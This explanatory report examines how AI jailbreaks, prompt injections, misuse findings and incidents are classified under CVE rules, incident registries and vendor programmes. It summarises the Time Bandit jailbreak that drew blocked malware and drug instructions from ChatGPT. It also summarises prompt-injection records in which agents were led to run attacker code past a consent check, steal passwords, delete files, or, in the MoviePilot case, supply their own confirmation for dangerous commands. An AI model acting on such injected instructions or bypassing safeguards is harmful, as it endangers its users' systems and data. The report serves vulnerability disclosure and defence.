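# Which AI system flaws, misuse findings and near-misses count as reportable incidents

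## What is the difference between a flaw, a misuse finding, a near-miss and an incident?

A flaw or incident in an AI system is reportable if it meets some organisation's rules for a public record, a severity rating or a formal report. Security databases list weaknesses in products, AI incident registries collect accounts of harm, AI companies invite outsiders to report problems with their models, and some governments require developers to report the most serious events. These organisations wrote their rules separately, so one can accept a finding that another rejects.

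A case from November 2024 shows the difficulty. David Kuszmar, a freelance AI security researcher, found a method, later known as Time Bandit, to make ChatGPT give instructions that its safeguards normally block, such as how to make drugs, weapons or malware. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, which relays his interview with the news site BleepingComputer, OpenAI referred him to Bugcrowd, a platform that handles bug reports for companies, and the FBI and other US authorities showed no interest. He and BleepingComputer tried OpenAI again, without success. Kuszmar then went to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US organisation that passes vulnerability reports to the companies concerned, and its staff reached OpenAI.

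CERT/CC published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* on 30 January 2025. Its staff had reproduced the bypass several times. ChatGPT removed the prompt, with a notice that it violated usage policies, and then answered it anyway. The note's impact section lists what a motivated attacker might do, including mass-producing phishing emails, but names no victim. Nobody had reported any harm, and it was unclear who should record that a chatbot had given forbidden help, or what kind of record it should be.

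Kuszmar's trouble finding a recipient is common. According to *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on flaw reporting, even experienced AI researchers struggle to work out where to send a report. Recipients do not share reports by default, which matters most when the same flaw affects many companies' models.

### Who keeps the records

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives publicly disclosed vulnerabilities identifiers, so that people in different organisations can be confident they are discussing the same vulnerability. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), which the programme authorises to assign identifiers and publish the records, do most of the work. Many CNAs make the affected products; others are research groups, national response teams or bounty providers. Participation is voluntary, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026),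 but CNAs must follow the rules.

NIST, the US standards agency, runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which takes in every CVE record and adds analysis to some, such as severity scores and lists of affected products.

AI companies run bounty programmes that let outsiders submit flaws, often for payment, and the company decides what to accept. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, opened one in mid-2026 for jailbreaks that get a model to help with hacking.

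AI incident databases collect public accounts of harm. The best known is the AI Incident Database (AIID). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs another, the AI Incidents Monitor. Some laws, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, require companies to report certain events to regulators.

### The terms

These terms come partly from computer security and partly from accident reporting. They are easier to tell apart when applied to a single system, here a hypothetical bank's customer-service chatbot that can change the email address on an account.

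| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | A condition in a product that could, in some circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability | The chatbot cannot reliably tell the bank's instructions from text that someone else wrote. |
| Vulnerability | A weakness that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, or to violate a security policy | A stranger can talk the chatbot into changing the address on another person's account. |
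| Exploit | The working method or code that takes advantage of a vulnerability | A thief has a message that reliably brings about the change. |
| Jailbreak | A way of prompting a model so that it produces what its safeguards should block | A user coaxes the chatbot into writing malware. |
| Prompt injection | Instructions placed in material that an AI system reads, so that it acts against its user's or operator's wishes | A customer uploads an invoice, and the chatbot obeys hidden text that a fraudster put there. |
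| Misuse finding | Evidence that people can use, or have used, an AI system to cause harm on purpose | Investigators learn that a gang drafts its scam letters with the chatbot. |
| Hazard | An event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident | The bank lets the chatbot change addresses with no check by staff. |
| Near-miss | An event that could readily have caused harm but did not | A thief takes over an account and orders a transfer, which an employee happens to stop. |
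| Incident | An event in which an AI system plays a part in harm or, on some definitions, near harm | The transfer goes through and the customer loses the money. |

*Flaw* is looser than any of these. It covers weaknesses and vulnerabilities, and people also apply it to model behaviour that fits neither definition.

Jailbreaks are hard to classify under security definitions of a vulnerability. The *CWE Glossary* from MITRE, the US non-profit that catalogues types of software weakness, defines a vulnerability by its effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that secrets leak, data changes or a service stops working. Time Bandit, as CERT/CC described it, had none of these effects on ChatGPT. The CVE Program has a wider definition, which includes conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". It is debatable whether a chatbot's rule against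 explaining drug manufacture is a security policy or just a content rule. One of the definitions that NIST has collected from its own publications is broader still, "A condition that enables a threat event to occur", and Time Bandit would easily meet it.

CERT/CC called Time Bandit a vulnerability without arguing the point, but not every company accepts that label. In April 2025, CERT/CC published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). One vendor replied that it had investigated and found a traditional jailbreak rather than an architectural vulnerability. It also said that its model had made up the supposedly secret internal settings it revealed, so nothing had leaked. If the vendor was right about the facts, the only remaining disagreement was whether to call the jailbreak a vulnerability.

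Prompt injection fits the security definitions better than jailbreaking, where the user tries to get round the rules. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user is usually taking control of something, and the user is often the victim.

A misuse finding need not involve a flaw. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the example of a scammer who makes a deepfake with a tool that works as its designers intended. The scam has a victim even though a security engineer would have nothing to patch. The categories can also overlap. For example, Time Bandit was a jailbreak, and the demonstration that it could yield malware instructions was a misuse finding.

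People disagree about *incident* too. OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* reserves the word for actual harm and calls potential dangers hazards. Its list of harms, as quoted by beSpacific, includes injury, disrupted infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The AIID's editors count near harm as well. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), a survey of the field, attributes the same wider definition to the OECD's 2025 reporting framework, but that seems to conflict with the OECD's own summary of its terms. A registry that uses the wider definition will include events that a registry using the narrower one leaves out, so their totals will not be comparable.

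The word "incident" can also cause confusion because people who design AI reporting schemes often borrow from aviation, where an incident is less serious than an accident. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* gives the example of a small cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew quickly puts it out and an accident if it burns someone. An aviation incident is therefore closer to what the table above calls a near-miss.

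### Records of conditions and records of events

The different terms reflect the fact that vulnerability databases record conditions, while incident registries record events. A CVE record states that a certain product can fail in a certain way, which is true or false whether or not anyone ever exploits it. An AIID entry has a date and fields for the people or organisations who suffered, or nearly suffered, the harm.

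Suppose the bank's chatbot has its address-changing flaw for six months, and thieves use it against forty customers. A vulnerability database would have one record, which would be just as valid if nobody had exploited the flaw. The AIID might have one entry for the whole campaign, or several if some of the thefts were well documented individually. It would have no incident for the months before the first theft. For that period, its editors could file at most an *AI issue*, their term for a hazard or flaw that nobody has yet tied to a harmful or nearly harmful event. Repairing the chatbot would end the flaw, but the thefts would stay in the registry because they are past events.

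An incident can also occur without a vulnerability. The deepfake scam did, so a reader who searched only CVE records would not find it. Incident counts are therefore a poor guide to the number of flaws, and flaw counts to the number of people harmed.

The distinction between a condition and an event is not always clear. The OECD's definitions of incident and hazard, as reproduced by beSpacific, both include a "circumstance" as well as an event, so a standing danger can be a hazard before anything has happened. But the distinction holds for most purposes, and it explains why Time Bandit clearly belonged in a security organisation's files and did not belong among the AIID's incidents.

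### Four separate decisions

Arguments about whether something "counts" tend to treat four decisions as one, though different people make them on different grounds: whether a flaw exists, whether it gets its own record, how urgent it is, and whether anyone has a duty to report it.

Whether a flaw exists depends on the facts and on how "flaw" is defined. The CVE Program requires CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to settle this before they assign an identifier. Whether the flaw then gets its own record depends partly on how flaws are counted, because two symptoms may share one cause. The program's main test is whether engineers could fix one without fixing the other.

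A flaw's urgency is also separate from its existence. Submissions of new CVE records to the NVD rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and analysts could not keep up even though they processed nearly 42,000 in 2025. Since April 2026, NIST has continued to list every record but promptly analyses only those that meet its priority criteria, and labels the rest "lowest priority" (NIST, 2026). NIST's staff acknowledge that some of these may still have a significant impact on the systems they affect, so the label reflects a judgement about where to direct effort across the whole field and does not guarantee a particular user's safety. Jailbreak ratings can also distinguish existence from urgency. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that Anthropic published in July 2026 has a bottom level, "Informational", for techniques that get past the safeguards but give an attacker nothing new.

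A duty to report usually comes from law and applies to particular companies for particular kinds of event. In most cases, a freelance researcher who finds a flaw is not required to report it.

Each decision had a different result for Time Bandit. CERT/CC reproduced it and OpenAI said it had mitigated it, so the flaw existed on any ordinary reading. heise online reported that BleepingComputer could still make it work with small changes. CERT/CC recorded the flaw in note VU#733789, which shows no CVE identifier. There is little evidence about its urgency. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024, published 45 days later and gave no severity score. Neither CERT/CC nor heise online mentions that anyone had a legal duty to report it.

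A dispute in June 2026 shows how much answers to this question can differ. Amazon researchers had used prompts to get Fable 5, an Anthropic model with tight restrictions on hacking help, to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June placed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The controls lasted until 30 June.

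Anthropic officials told the government that the finding did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems, a source at the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Yet Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the technique a bypass and says that a new filter the company trained stops it in over 99% of cases. Those positions are compatible only if a safeguard can fail at its cautious outer edge without being flawed, which is roughly what Anthropic argued. Anthropic considered the finding a minor jailbreak, while the government treated it as grounds for immediate controls. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing it down, but Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, with whom Anthropic had shared the Amazon report, also told Axios that the government's response seemed out of line with what the researchers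 had found. Anthropic acknowledged that developers had no agreed standard for which jailbreaks to treat as most urgent, and that governments had none for when to act.

The software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 identified need to be assessed separately. They are in the code that the model examined, so a CNA responsible for that code could judge each one on its merits, regardless of any conclusion about Fable 5's safeguards.

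## How does the CVE system decide that a weakness gets its own record?

When staff at a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) receive a report of a flaw, they decide whether a vulnerability exists, whether to assign it an identifier, and how many identifiers the report needs. The CVE Program's operational rules govern these decisions. Version 4.2.0 of the rules has been in force since 25 August 2026 and does not apply retroactively, so older records may have been assessed under earlier rules.

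In the CVE rules, "must" marks an obligation, "should" a recommendation, and "may" an option. Most of the rules on whether a vulnerability exists are recommendations, which leave a CNA some discretion, but several of the rules on counting vulnerabilities are obligations.

### Whether a vulnerability exists

The CVE programme's definition of a vulnerability covers violations of a security policy as well as harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The policy can be implicit, so a supplier need not have written it down.

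Rule 4.1.2 then excludes anything that has no security impact. A photo editor that saves pictures in the wrong colours has only a bug. If a doctored picture lets a stranger run programs on the owner's computer, the editor has a vulnerability, because the stranger has gained access. Even a small increase in access is enough, since the test depends on the kind of effect and not its size.

If a product's supplier determines that the product has a vulnerability, other CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) should agree. Version 3.0 of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules* (2020) was stricter and required everyone to accept the product owner's view.

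Default settings are harder to judge. If a company ships a home router with remote access switched on and the same password on every unit, CNAs should treat that as a vulnerability, because the factory settings let an attacker in. They should also treat surprising or poorly documented defaults as vulnerabilities, but they may decide otherwise if a default is widely known and consistently documented. If the router ships with remote access off and the owner switches it on, knowing from the manual what that does, the change should not count as a vulnerability.

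Version 4.0, in effect from 2024, already had a separate rule excluding well-documented changes like the owner's. The CVE Program's only sentence on insecure defaults at that time said that they should count as vulnerabilities. In the current text, the program acknowledges that these decisions are complicated and may attract more disputes than others. The new text gives CNAs better guidance, but suppliers can now also argue that the manual mentioned the problem.

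Brute-force attacks usually fall outside the definition. Enough traffic will overwhelm almost any website, so flooding one until it stops responding does not reveal a vulnerability. A CNA may still decide there is a vulnerability if the supplier left out a common defence, such as a limit on how much of the server's capacity one visitor can use. Physical attacks are similar. Stealing a phone does not exploit a cybersecurity vulnerability, but a way to bypass a feature that erases the phone's data after several wrong passwords should count as one.

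Rule 4.1.6 covers tools that nobody expects to work every time, such as virus scanners. Getting past "inherently imperfect" detection should not count as a vulnerability unless, for example, the technique is fundamentally ineffective or the product has a specific vulnerability in how it applies the technique. Missing a new virus is a known limit of scanners, but if a malformed file can switch a scanner off, the scanner has a coding error that its supplier can fix, and that error can have a record. Version 4.0 gave a different example of an exception, a product that explicitly claimed to detect a particular pattern and failed to do so. The CVE Program has dropped that example, which shifts attention from what the supplier claims to how the product is engineered. It has also extended the rule to techniques that make exploitation harder, which matters for the filters around AI models.

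A product can also become vulnerable without any change to its code. Faster computers have made some old encryption methods insecure, and sending data unencrypted has become less acceptable. Rule 4.1.13 allows CNAs to recognise such changes as new vulnerabilities, and cites CVE-2020-29380, a record about an unencrypted protocol, as an example. However, a CNA must not treat the end of a supplier's support for a product as a vulnerability in itself, even though it may leave users worse off over time.

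The CVE Program's present rules define a vulnerability, but they still expect CNAs to use judgement about the strength of the evidence and about whether anyone has violated a security policy. Two competent CNAs could also disagree about whether a default is "widely known" or a scanner "fundamentally ineffective". The vulnerability database VulDB is therefore too generous when it claims, in its guide *CNA Rules*, that the rules provide "a clear definition" of what the programme accepts as a vulnerability. The programme was franker in 2020, when it wrote that it did not adhere to a strict definition and mostly left the matter to CNAs.

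CNAs can also apply their own tests. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, a CNA for software connected with the Erlang programming language, has a checklist that includes whether an attacker could exploit the flaw in a normal, supported set-up. The programme's rules contain no general requirement of that kind.

### Whether it gets an identifier

Rule 4.2.2.1 recommends that a CNA assign an identifier to a vulnerability if three conditions hold. The CNA must have reasonable evidence that the vulnerability exists. Someone must have disclosed it publicly, or the CNA must expect that someone will. It must also fall within the CNA's scope, which is the products or findings the CNA has agreed to cover. For a software company, that usually means its own products.

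None of these conditions concerns severity. A publicly known flaw should get an identifier whether it lets an attacker learn one harmless setting or take over the whole machine. A record must include an affected product (or one that may be affected), the type or cause of the vulnerability, a description and a public reference. It does not need a severity score, though CNAs can add one, and others use scores to decide what to fix first.

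The next rule, 4.2.2.2, recommends that a CNA disclose a vulnerability and assign it an identifier if it could cause significant harm, or if people other than the CNA or supplier need to act on it or assess their risk. Significant harm is a reason for disclosure here, not a threshold a vulnerability must meet to get a record. Suppose a company finds and fixes a minor flaw in a web service that runs only on its own servers, and no customer has to do anything. Neither ground applies, so the company can keep the flaw private. If it does, and nobody else is likely to disclose the flaw, it must not assign an identifier, because CVE records cover only vulnerabilities that are or will be public. But if a researcher then publishes the flaw, the ordinary conditions apply and it should get a record, however minor it was.

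Severity therefore affects whether a supplier should disclose a flaw that only it knows about, but not whether a publicly known flaw qualifies for a CVE record.

CNAs should assign identifiers whether or not a fix is available, including for products that no longer receive fixes. They must not base a decision solely on the type of technology, and the CVE Program gives cloud services and artificial intelligence as examples. Version 3.0 of the program's rules restricted identifiers for flaws in services that customers did not control. No CNA could assign one to a flaw in somebody else's service, and the service's owner could assign one only if customers or other companies had to act. Version 4.0 made a large change by removing both restrictions, so a flaw in a purely online service can now have a record, with a tag to show that the product exists only as a hosted service.

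Rule 4.2.10 excludes products that have never been publicly available, such as a payroll program a company wrote for its own staff. Outsiders have little use for a shared name for a flaw in software they cannot obtain. CNAs also must not assign identifiers to flaws that a programmer deliberately put into a product for teaching or research.

Under the CVE rules, a CNA that has made a reasonable effort and still cannot reach a clear decision should err on the side of assigning a CVE ID, so that people can identify and discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. A CNA can withdraw an unjustified record later, but a flaw without an identifier is difficult to track across products, advisories and scanning tools. Because some records are created when a CNA is unsure, a CVE record does not prove that everyone agrees there is a vulnerability.

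### How many identifiers a report needs

One report often describes several problems, and one problem often affects several products, so the CVE Program needs a rule for how many identifiers to assign. It once decided by the type of vulnerability. Its *CVE Counting* (2016), a draft for public comment, proposed deciding instead by whether each problem can be fixed independently, which is still the main test today.

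Version 3.0 defined a vulnerability as independently fixable if engineers could fix it without also fixing any other reported vulnerability. A supplier that repairs five unrelated flaws in one update still has five vulnerabilities, because each could be fixed separately. Flaws that depend on each other completely count as one vulnerability and must share an identifier.

Suppose a photo editor, a chat app and a scanning program all use the same library to open image files. A researcher finds three problems:

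- The library miscalculates the size of certain images, a mistake that programmers call an integer overflow.
- It then writes data beyond the memory it has set aside, a buffer overflow, but only after it has miscalculated the size.
- All three products also follow a published standard for sending pictures to printers. The standard requires every device to accept the same fixed password and offers no alternative. Each company wrote its own code for this part.

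The CVE rules assign two identifiers to the three problems in these three products. The miscalculation gets one identifier for all three products because they share the vulnerable code. The buffer overflow doesn't get its own because it cannot happen without the miscalculation. The printing standard gets one, even though the companies wrote separate code, because no company could have followed the standard safely.

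When the three companies later update the library, they create no new vulnerabilities, so they get no new identifiers. Their security notices should cite the library's existing identifier.

Small changes to the facts alter the total:

| Facts | Image-handling identifiers | Printing identifiers | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| As described above | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The buffer overflow can also happen without the miscalculation, and engineers could fix it separately | 2 | 1 | 3 |
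| Each company wrote its own image code and made the same two linked mistakes | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| The printing standard has a secure option, which all three companies failed to use | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The last row differs from the first because responsibility lies with each company. If the standard can be used safely, each company has made its own mistake and can correct it alone.

A CNA may not know all these facts, and what it should do then depends on which one is missing. If it is unsure whether two issues can be fixed independently, it should assign one identifier. If it is unsure whether several products share the vulnerable code, or whether a standard has a safe option, it should assign separate ones. A CNA that could not examine the code of the three image-handling products might therefore assign three identifiers where a better-informed one would assign one. It can merge them later, but until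 then the number of identifiers depends partly on how much the CNA knew.

The main test is also open to interpretation. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation takes "independently fixable" to mean that a change to the affected product alone can solve the problem. This reading concerns where the fix belongs, whereas the 2020 definition separates one flaw from another, so the two can give different answers. In the first row of the table, a company could not fix the printing standard by changing only its own product and still follow the standard. A CNA using the foundation's checklist might therefore hesitate to assign anything, although the programme's rules require one identifier.

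The current rules forbid giving each product its own identifier when the products share the same code, but NVD's older *CNAs and CVE Counting* describes doing so.

A shared identifier doesn't show users how serious a flaw is in each product. A flaw in a library may be dangerous in the chat app, which opens pictures from strangers, and almost harmless in the scanning program, which opens only its own. The CVE Program's newsletter, *CVE Announce* (2026), describes a pilot that lets suppliers add information to a shared record about how the flaw affects their own products. The pilot doesn't increase the number of records.

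### Who decides, and how quickly

The CNA with the most appropriate scope gets the first opportunity to assign an identifier, which the CVE Program calls the right of first refusal. This CNA is often the product's supplier. In the library example, if the photo editor's company discovers the miscalculation first and the library's developers are a CNA, the company must notify them and give them the first opportunity to assign an identifier.

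Version 4.0 of the rules introduced the right. Work on that version began in early 2022 and took more than two years, according to Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules*. The programme's podcast, We Speak CVE, described the right as a new fundamental concept used throughout the rules.

The programme's hierarchy determines what happens after a refusal. A Root is an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs, and a top-level Root supervises Roots. A CNA of last resort handles vulnerabilities that no other CNA covers. MITRE is a top-level Root and a CNA of last resort, and it provides the programme's secretariat.

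If a flaw is already public, the CNA with the right of first refusal has 72 hours to respond to a request. It loses that right if it refuses, does not reply in time, or has already announced that it will not assign identifiers in such cases. A Root must then decide for itself whether a vulnerability exists. If it finds one, it must direct another CNA to assign an identifier within 72 hours of learning about the refusal. A public flaw should therefore have an identifier within about six days of the request, provided that the Root promptly learns that the first CNA refused or failed to answer.

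After publicly disclosing an identifier, a CNA should publish the record within 24 hours and must do so within 72. Until it does, people who see the identifier in a security notice may find nothing when they look it up. If the CNA misses the deadline, its Root may tell a CNA of last resort to publish the record instead.

The rules are different for a flaw that is not yet public. If the supplier's CNA agrees that there is a vulnerability but chooses not to assign an identifier, the requester can go to a CNA of last resort, or assign the identifier directly if they work for a CNA with suitable scope. If the supplier's CNA denies that there is a vulnerability, the requester must begin a dispute. Under version 4.0 of the rules, both kinds of refusal led to a dispute. The current version avoids a dispute when both sides agree that the vulnerability exists, but it also gives a supplier that wants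 to avoid a record a reason to deny the vulnerability rather than admit it and decline to assign an identifier.

### Disputed and rejected records

A participant on a CVE mailing list named two kinds of dispute as particularly hard to resolve: claims that something is not a vulnerability, and arguments about whether to split or merge identifiers (CVE Program, 2017). These disputes concern the decisions about existence and counting, where the rules still leave most to judgement.

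A disputed record is different from a rejected one. We Speak CVE's *CVE Records States and Tags* explains that a record can be in one of three states: reserved, published or rejected. "Disputed" is a tag, which can stay on a record temporarily or indefinitely. The record must explain the disagreement, and programme members who display the record must show that explanation.

Rejection means people should stop using the identifier. A CNA may reject a published record if it concludes that no vulnerability exists, or that two identifiers cover the same vulnerability. When it merges identifiers, it should consider which one came first and which one people already use. It must also reject identifiers that it reserved but never used, which account for most rejections.

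*All American CVE Rejects*, by the security company runZero, counted 31,103 records for 2023, of which 603 were rejected. CNAs had never published 517 of the rejected records and withdrew the other 86 after publication. Only 17 of those 86 had been in dispute. Another 126 records, about 0.4% of the total, carried the disputed tag at the time of the count. runZero was surprised by how low this figure was and suggested that the dispute process might be too much trouble for most people. If that is right, the small number of disputes does not show that CNAs and researchers nearly always agree.

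MITRE reports that disputes are more common after a record is published than before. They can arise because a supplier had no process for handling security reports, or because of poor communication. In some of these cases, the supplier may not have properly seen the claim until the record was public.

### Reliance on the supplier's judgement

The main problem with the CVE system is that companies usually get the first say on whether their own products have vulnerabilities. Asking them first makes sense because their engineers know the code. But a public record can embarrass a company and create work for its staff, so companies also have reasons to deny that a vulnerability exists.

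The programme depends heavily on suppliers and other volunteers. Members of the CVE Board, which approves the rules, told The Record that the programme has about 470 contributors and that about 90% of the database's material comes from voluntary contributions. A central body that checked every decision would need far more staff, and companies that disliked its decisions could leave.

The rules limit the supplier's power. Other CNAs should agree when a supplier confirms a vulnerability, but no such rule applies when it denies one. For public flaws, if the supplier refuses, the decision passes to a Root. Since 2026, the CVE Program has also required each CNA to offer a way to request identifiers that does not impose terms restricting the work of assigning identifiers and publishing records. A CNA that fails to do so gives up its right of first refusal. A company that accepts reports only from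 people who first promise secrecy would probably lose that right.

People can also complain to the CNA's Root. Red Hat, a software company that is a Root, lists refusal to assign an identifier as one of the grounds for a complaint. If Red Hat assigns one after such a complaint, it must document the dispute with the original CNA in the record. The CVE Board may remove a CNA from the programme for serious or repeated rule breaches.

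Minutes of the CVE Board describe a case in which these remedies worked. A researcher had reported a flaw to a vendor that was a CNA and so had the first opportunity to decide whether the flaw got a record. A second CNA took the case to MITRE on the researcher's behalf. The two CNAs at first disagreed about whether there was a vulnerability, but MITRE put them in contact with each other, and the second CNA eventually published a record.

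The researcher in that case had another CNA to argue for them, and someone acting alone may find it harder. Plugin Vulnerabilities (2023) complained that a CNA could ignore a dispute, even though the procedure required it to acknowledge one within three business days. The complaint was about the first dispute policy, which the CVE Program (2022) introduced in September 2022. According to VulDB, a second version took effect on 2 July 2025, so the criticism may no longer fully apply.

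The remedies are also quicker once a flaw is public. If a researcher publishes a finding, the supplier has 72 hours to respond before a Root takes over. If the finding is unpublished and the supplier denies the problem, the researcher must go through a dispute, and the operational rules set no 72-hour limit for resolving it. The rules do not encourage early publication, and attackers may learn from it about a flaw that nobody has fixed, but a frustrated researcher could reasonably conclude that it is the faster way to get a record.

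A smaller concern is that MITRE may hear appeals against its own records. If a supplier objects to a record from MITRE's CNA of last resort, its first appeal may have to go to MITRE's top-level Root, though a different team may well handle it. The programme also has a Council of Roots above the individual hierarchies.

None of these remedies helps if the supplier finds a flaw itself, repairs it and tells nobody, because no outsider knows enough to start a dispute. The supplier should disclose the flaw if it could cause significant harm, but that is only a recommendation, and the supplier judges the potential for harm. The US cybersecurity agency CISA updated its guidance to federal agencies on 25 August 2026, the day the current rules took effect. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), the guidance warns agencies that the CVE programme is not a comprehensive list of vulnerabilities and that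 they should also fix flaws missing from it.

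## Which flaws in AI systems do the CVE system and AI companies accept?

Under CVE rule 4.2.3, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) cannot reject a flaw just because it is in a chatbot. This is the only CVE rule on existence and assignment that mentions artificial intelligence. A CNA can still reject the flaw for failing one of the ordinary tests, which are hard to apply to a product whose behaviour comes partly from training and partly from code.

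### Ordinary bugs in AI software

Much of an AI product is conventional software. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, are kept in a file. Other programs load that file, pass users' messages to the model, store conversations and check who has logged in. These programs can have the same kinds of flaw as other conventional software, such as a photo editor.

Developers who use Python can save a model in a format called pickle, and opening a pickle file can run a program hidden inside it. If an AI company's software opens a stranger's pickle file without precautions, the stranger can take over the computer. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* opposes CVE records for models in nearly all cases, but accepts them for this kind of flaw because the fault is in the loading software. Converting the file to a safer format removes the danger without changing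 the model. The CVE tests are easy to apply to this flaw because the loading program is the product, the stranger has gained access, and the program's developers can fix it.

### Prompt injection that gets past a permission check

CVE-2026-78379 is a prompt injection that passed the same tests. It affects Strands Agents Tools, an Amazon package that lets AI agents (models that take actions as well as answer questions) do things on a computer. One tool, `python_repl`, runs Python code and normally requires a person's consent first. Another, `batch`, runs other tools and passes settings to them, including `non_interactive_mode`, which skips the consent request. An attacker could write a prompt that made the agent call `python_repl` through `batch` with that setting on, and the attacker's code would then run without anyone's approval.

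Amazon, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), published the record itself on 25 August 2026, a day after reserving the identifier. The copy in GCVE's public listing, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, includes an assessment by CISA, which knew of no exploitation. Amazon still rated the flaw critical.

The consent request is a security boundary, a line between levels of access that the product is meant to enforce. Crossing it lets a remote attacker run programs on someone else's machine, which is plainly a security impact. The record lists all versions before 0.8.5 as affected and includes an instruction to upgrade. Amazon could also fix the flaw without retraining any model. After the upgrade, a clever prompt may still cause an agent to try to run hostile code, but a person should have the chance to refuse.

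Amazon classified the flaw under CWE-1427, an entry in MITRE's list of software weaknesses. The entry covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that the model fails to tell users' input from the developer's instructions. Max Rattray of the security firm Praetorian submitted the entry in June 2024, according to the *Common Weakness Enumeration* listing by CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre.

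Read literally, CWE-1427 describes a weakness that most products built on language models share to some degree. A CNA still has to show that an attacker can do something harmful with it. Other records in the class do so:

- In GitLab, a service where programmers store and discuss code, an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private discussion, as CIRCL records under CVE-2024-3303.
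- A later GitLab flaw could have let one user's text cause an AI agent to run commands that the system attributed to other users.
- Context7, which supplies documentation to AI coding agents, could pass on poisoned instructions that made an agent steal passwords and delete files.
- MoviePilot, a media program, let its agent read web pages and torrent descriptions. Hidden instructions there could make the agent run commands, and the agent itself could supply the confirmation that dangerous commands required.

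By mid-October 2026, GCVE listed 19 records in this class. More than that probably have a CVE record, since a CNA can file a prompt injection under an older class, such as command injection.

### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak usually crosses no such boundary. The user gets forbidden text in their own conversation, but nobody else's data leaks and nobody takes control of a computer. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) reports that Google gave this as a reason for excluding jailbreaks from its security programme.

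A flaw that lets users break a chatbot's content rules could also qualify under the wider CVE definition, if a CNA decides that those rules are a security policy. The CVE Program leaves that decision to each CNA, so two CNAs could reasonably disagree.

Even a CNA that took the wider view would have to apply rule 4.1.6, on "inherently imperfect" detection and mitigation. AI companies train models to refuse harmful requests and put filters around them, but neither method works every time. A new phrasing that slips past a filter is much like a new virus that slips past a scanner, which under the rule should not count as a vulnerability. But if a filter ignores everything after the first thousand words of a message, anyone can defeat it by writing a long introduction. The rule's exception would apply in that case, because the filter has a specific fault that engineers can correct.

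Time Bandit may belong on either side of this line, because ChatGPT removed the offending prompt and then answered it anyway. The filter may have detected the request while another part of the system failed to stop the reply. That would be a fault in how OpenAI built the safeguard, and a better candidate for a CVE record than a prompt the filter missed. Someone without access to OpenAI's systems could not tell which had happened.

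The rules also have an exception for techniques that are fundamentally ineffective. Applying it to AI safeguards would be a very broad reading, because it would treat the general difficulty of controlling language models as a vulnerability in every one of them. It could be argued that safeguards qualify if a single jailbreak defeats many companies' models, as CERT/CC reported in April 2025.

A CNA that still cannot decide after a reasonable effort should assign an identifier. This is less helpful when the CNA that decides first is the company that made the model, as is often the case, because the company may have no doubts.

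### Memorised training data and other statistical behaviour

Models sometimes memorise parts of their training data and repeat them. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients' letters and releases it publicly, and a stranger gets it to recite one of the letters. That is a harm to confidentiality. NVIDIA would reply that the model was only doing what its training equipped it to do, but under the CVE definition, a product that works as its makers built it is still vulnerable if someone can exploit a weakness in it and cause harm.

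A model that recites a well-known poem has not revealed a secret, so this is not a vulnerability. Bias and invented facts can seriously harm people, but they usually don't count as vulnerabilities either, because they don't give an attacker any access. An example is a chatbot that gets a politician's birthday wrong.

The security impact of adversarial inputs, which are small changes that make a model misread something, depends even more on the setting. Suppose a pattern on a pair of glasses makes a model mistake one person for another. In a photo album, this only produces a wrong label, but if the model controls a locked door, it lets a stranger into the building. NVIDIA lists memorisation, bias and susceptibility to adversarial inputs as inherent properties of models, but only some of these cases have a security impact.

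### Whether a model can have its own record

When a flaw has a security impact, a CNA must still decide which product to name in the CVE record. NVIDIA proposes two tests for naming a model. The model must have failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and the problem must be specific enough to that model for an identifier to help users find and fix it. NVIDIA believes that nearly all proposed records fail both tests, because techniques for extracting data or misleading a model work on models in general. It instead faults applications that give strangers unrestricted access to the model or fail to check the model's output.

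NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into part of a website, such as its search box. The database runs the commands as designed. Security teams attribute the flaw to the website because it passed the text to the database.

The comparison is imperfect because a website can send a database its commands and the visitor's text separately, which makes mixing them an avoidable mistake. Language models have no equally dependable separation. Cisco, a maker of network equipment, notes that AI systems generally do not keep control instructions distinct from the data they process. An application developer can limit the damage, as Amazon did with its consent request, but cannot remove the underlying problem.

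Under rule 4.2.14, vulnerable applications that rely on the same model get separate identifiers if there is a secure way to use the model, and share one if there is not. A CNA should therefore give each vulnerable application its own identifier if it thinks developers can use language models safely by restricting what the models may do, or if it is unsure. Only a CNA convinced that safe use is impossible would have grounds to assign a single identifier to the shared problem. The application-level records for Amazon, GitLab and MoviePilot fit this reading.

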